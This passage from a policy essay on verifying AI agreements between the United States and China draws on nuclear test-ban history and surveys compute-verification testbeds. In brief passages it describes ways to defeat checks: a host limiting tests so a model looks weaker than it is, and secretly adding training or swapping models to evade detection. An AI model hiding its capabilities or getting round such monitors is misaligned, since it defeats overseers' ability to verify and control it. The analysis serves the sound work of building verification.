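A third-party testing body could publish a verdict, or it could supply measurements and leave the judgement to governments, as the IDC does for seismic events. METR's assessment instead gave readers a conclusion and withheld most of the best evidence. That may be enough for a public that already trusts METR, but a rival government would have to take both METR and the redactions on trust.

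An official verdict can carry political weight. In June 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let its inspectors name those responsible for chemical attacks. The investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Russia and Syria rejected the findings, but other governments could cite an international body instead of an American intelligence report. The vote also deepened a split within the organisation, and an AI secretariat with only two major members might not survive such a split.

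An AI secretariat that left judgement to governments couldn't share a test of a model's weapons capabilities as freely as the IDC shares its recordings. But if it published only a score, governments couldn't tell whether the testers had got the model to perform as well as it can.

A third-party tester could publish the details needed to interpret a score. These include the number of attempts, the token budget, whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, whether anyone fine-tuned the model, and which requests the host refused. Most of this reveals little about the weights or the questions. Each government could then combine this with its own intelligence to decide whether the prover had broken the agreement.

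The secretariat's staff would still have to judge for themselves whether their access was good enough for a low score to count as evidence, because only they would have seen the test. If they could not make that judgement, a host could restrict the test until the model was bound to fail, and then present the result as an international finding that the model was safe.

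## Joint development of instruments that both sides trust

American and Chinese specialists who tested a model together would each suspect the other's equipment. Their governments could reduce this suspicion by developing the equipment jointly and trying it out before a treaty depended on it. American and Soviet scientists did this with equipment for monitoring nuclear tests, in some cases while both countries were still conducting them.

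### From a Geneva conference to a trial network

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Governments had not yet agreed on a ban. The title of the experts' report, cited in Physics Today's *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*, refers only to "a Possible Agreement". The experts recommended a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they expected to have a good chance of identifying underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons.

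The experts had very little data, because the United States had conducted only one fully contained underground nuclear test. More American tests that October produced weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more explosions would have been indistinguishable from earthquakes on their network. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the experts' conclusions. The American government then funded Project Vela, a large research programme that set up about 120 standard seismic stations around the world.

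In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share seismic data. Many governments disliked depending on the few states that could afford their own sophisticated monitoring, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The group had no power to negotiate a nuclear test ban, so its members could work on the technical problems while their governments disagreed about whether to have one.

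The group ran three technical tests. In 1984, 37 countries sent in figures, such as arrival times, that analysts had read off their recordings. In 1991 they also exchanged sections of the recordings themselves, which four experimental data centres analysed. The third test began in January 1995, with a data centre near Washington and a network about as large as today's primary seismic network.

The National Academy of Sciences says the centre listed about 100,000 events in five years, usually publishing each day's list three to five days later. Once or twice a year, an event such as a mine collapse needed special study. When the test ban opened for signature in 1996, governments could already look at a working network as well as a plan. The IDC in Vienna took over many of the centre's procedures in February 2000.

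### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that negotiators wrote the treaty in five weeks. Scientists from either side could go to a blackboard during formal meetings and argue their case.

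The treaty required each side to reveal the yields of some earlier tests and describe the surrounding rock, so that the other could calibrate its formulas. But the two sides were to exchange this data only on ratification, which was delayed until 1990. From 1976 they observed the limit without the data they needed to check it.

The Americans had based their formula for estimating yield on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. Like the rock in Alaska, the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried waves well, so American estimates of Soviet tests needed a large downward correction. In 1977 a government review panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested,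 because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

Legal tests near the limit could therefore look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet cheating as established. Sykes (1987) disagreed, finding in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields. Decades later, Ifft wrote that, as far as he knew, it was still unclear whether any Soviet test had exceeded the limit.

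Officials also misrepresented the margin of error. American estimates had an uncertainty factor of 2, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had only about a one-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being measured at more than 600.

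Seismologists could have reduced the random error by combining measurements from different kinds of waves. If each of three independent methods has an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is:

*e*^(ln 2 ÷ √3) ≈ 1.5

A mistaken assumption about the rock would have skewed the estimates for every Soviet test in the same direction, so combining measurements would not have corrected the error. To correct it, the Americans needed Soviet explosions of known size.

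### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1979 American negotiators proposed putting a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then they had invaded Afghanistan, and Washington decided that its new controls on technology exports ruled out supplying the equipment.

Private scientists got around the deadlock. According to Physics Today, American researchers built contacts in the early 1980s with Soviet colleagues such as Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who became a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In May 1986 the academy agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to install three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

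Members of Congress proposed 12 official stations the next year, and the Soviet side seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union. In 1988 a group of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger joint programme with the academy. The programme also sent data from American stations to Moscow.

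### The two explosions of 1988

The Reagan administration preferred to measure an explosion's yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable down a second hole, about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. An instrument measured how fast the cable shortened, which gave the speed of the shock wave, and scientists calculated the yield from that speed. A one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

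Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats compare ways of measuring the yields of nuclear explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. That December, the two governments agreed to let each side measure one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that by June 1988, 34 American technicians were working at the Soviet site and six Soviet scientists had been in Nevada for three other American tests.

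The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August. CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, which was compatible with the CORRTEX readings given their claimed 30% margin of error. But the officials now had to explain why a reading above the limit didn't show a violation, after using similar readings to accuse the Soviet Union.

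On 14 September, American scientists used CORRTEX at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. According to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the experiments showed that the method was effective and unintrusive. The American government did not release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although a Soviet minister reportedly said his side had no objection to its release.

The experiment alone did not settle the dispute. In June 1988 the two sides exchanged the calibration data they had promised in 1974, and in 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions. Ringdal (1989), at NORSAR in Norway, could then check seismic measurements against the published figures. Van der Vink and Paine found that measurements of four recent explosions were all within 30% of the Soviet figures, the same margin claimed for CORRTEX. Four explosions are a small sample, and NORSAR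 had to trust the Soviet figures. But in February 1990 the American government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely".

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification rules that June, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Each side could measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons with CORRTEX or a similar method, and record certain tests at three seismic stations in the other's country. Under these rules, Soviet teams measured two American tests, but the Americans never measured a Soviet one because Gorbachev stopped testing in 1991.

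### Working rules for an AI version

Successful cooperation usually started with data the participants could safely reveal. The Group of Scientific Experts exchanged arrival times seven years before it exchanged full recordings in a major test. For AI, two governments could start with power readings and audit logs from published models, which would expose little about their best models.

The two governments could then calibrate their instruments on known events. Each could train a harmless model from public data using exactly 10²² FLOP, which would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Visitors from the other country would estimate the total compute from their own instruments and compare their estimate with the true figure. In a second round, the host would secretly add some training or use a different model for 1% of the replies. After enough rounds, both governments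 would know how often each method missed cheating and how often it raised a false alarm.

Each side should also bring its own equipment. In 1988 the Soviet Union had a method similar to CORRTEX, so neither country had to accept the other's instrument as the only evidence. The host will worry about what else a visiting instrument records. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Open Skies Treaty dealt with this for surveillance flights. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself.

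The evidence for a fourth rule, to settle technical disputes before political ones, is more mixed. The threshold treaty set a political limit first and left calibration for later, so any measurement error could lead to an accusation. In 1958 the Geneva experts did the technical work first, but their agreement collapsed within months because they had so little data. It therefore matters whether the two sides have tested their instruments, as well as whether their experts agree.

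Governments can also use technical work to delay a decision. CORRTEX requires a hole drilled beside the bomb before the test, so it can't detect a secret one. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials promoted it partly to delay a complete ban, and they cite a former Pentagon official who described this strategy. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the group that installed the 1986 stations, but the official's account supports the claim. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* describes the same tactic in earlier talks. Governments developing AI instruments could make this tactic harder to use by agreeing in advance on an acceptable error rate.

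### The first AI testbeds

Engineers have started building AI verification equipment, though not yet in a joint project between governments. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that uses network taps and the DiFR method to recompute a sample of work done on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis, fingerprints for network traffic and ways to confirm that a computer has wiped its memory.

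Amodo gives three examples of claims such systems could check: that chips are only running finished models, not training new ones; that a data centre is using a particular model that has passed agreed tests; and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The second is an identity claim, but none is a ceiling claim, so even a successful system would rely on someone else to measure what the model can do.

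The startup Lucid Computing is testing similar equipment on H100 servers in a European research institute that receives government funding. The cluster does ordinary work for its users, so the equipment has to work under real operating conditions. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the institute's red team decides how to attack the equipment without showing Lucid the test plan in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and Amodo's article says the red team will publish its failures too.

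This arrangement is better than letting a company choose its own tests, but a red team at one institute has fewer resources than a hostile government. Neither company's description includes results yet, so it is too early to say whether the equipment works against a determined cheat.

Lucid also offers researchers free use of a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there and doesn't guarantee any AI chips. Interest in the field is growing faster than its facilities. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

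Governments could pay for larger trials, as the United States did with Project Vela. The American think tank IFP has made two recommendations that have not yet been carried out: that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

### The joint paper of November 2026

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by Shih, Song and colleagues on 24 November 2026, examines how the United States and China could work together on verification. The paper, by American, Chinese and European researchers, draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how broad aims for AI could become specific claims that someone can check. For example, "our models are safe" is too vague to verify, whereas "this data centre runs only the model we tested in March" is specific enough to try to verify.

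They discuss three approaches, which they see as complementary. Roughly, the first relies on people examining a developer's work (oversight), the second on cryptographic evidence about a computation (proofs), and the third on equipment in chips or data centres (infrastructure).

The paper also considers how to organise research that both countries would trust. According to the paper, the mechanisms are at different stages of development, and finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Officials in both countries now have common terms for discussing the problem.

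Other Chinese researchers have written in favour of verification. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, calls for tamper-evident records and tests that third parties can repeat. Another, more cautious article from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security institute, predicts that sensitive military capabilities will make mutual transparency difficult in the near term.

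A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) also expresses doubt that the two countries can now reach binding, enforceable agreements. It suggests that each work on AI safety separately, in parallel. This would avoid many security problems, but each country would still have to persuade its rival to trust instruments that the rival had not helped test.

### Leaks and export controls

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could help a rival, because safety research can also make models more capable, partners may learn sensitive information, and one side could hide a flaw in shared equipment. They still conclude that verification methods may be among the better subjects for cooperation. Two of them, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the November paper, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the idea.

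Researchers can avoid many leaks by using published models and simple instruments. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

Joint development becomes harder as the trials get more realistic, because testing a tap on a company's largest cluster could reveal much more than testing it on one rack, including how the company connects its chips and organises training. A joint red team would also teach both sides how to defeat the equipment. But the two sides could fix the flaws the team found, whereas a government that found a flaw alone might keep it secret for later use.

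Export controls are a more practical obstacle. American rules restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, also cover some encryption software, which verification systems may need. These controls are a political choice, though. They stopped the Obninsk station after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but in 1988 the American government flew its own measuring equipment to Kazakhstan.

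Engineers can also design around the controls. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres. In the forum version of the draft, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Powerful chips rerun the work, while each side uses small, simple devices it trusts to handle the fingerprints and comparisons. A Chinese verifier could then bring a small device to an American data centre and use the AI chips already there.

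Borrowing chips would also help because recomputation is most sensitive when both sides use the same type of chip. The verifier would still need to check that the borrowed chips actually performed the calculation. It could recompute a few of the results on its own slower machines, provided the prover allowed those machines to handle the weights.

### Whether AI leaves enough time

Twenty years passed between the first meeting of the Group of Scientific Experts and the signing of the test ban. AI developers release new models every few months, so a verification system that took twenty years to develop would come too late for the models that worry governments today. Joint projects can be especially slow. Bucknall and colleagues point out that ITER, an international fusion project that includes rival powers, is nine years behind schedule.

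But much of seismology's delay was political. The United States could have had a station at Obninsk around 1980, and the calibration data that both sides promised in 1974 took 14 years to arrive. When the two governments wanted results, they went from the summit decision of December 1987 to the second joint explosion in only about nine months. AI engineers can also start with existing equipment, such as optical splitters and power meters.

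*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that research now could make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk. A state might trust an incomplete system too much, so the system's builders would have to publish what it can't detect.

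Seismologists also measured something that did not change over time. A kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1996 as in 1958, so data from old tests stayed useful. AI instruments will go out of date at different rates. A power meter may need only recalibration for a new generation of chips, but a set of test questions can become too easy within months. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development. Governments might therefore have to agree to slow down at a time when they can verify how chips are used but cannot yet reliably measure what the models can do.
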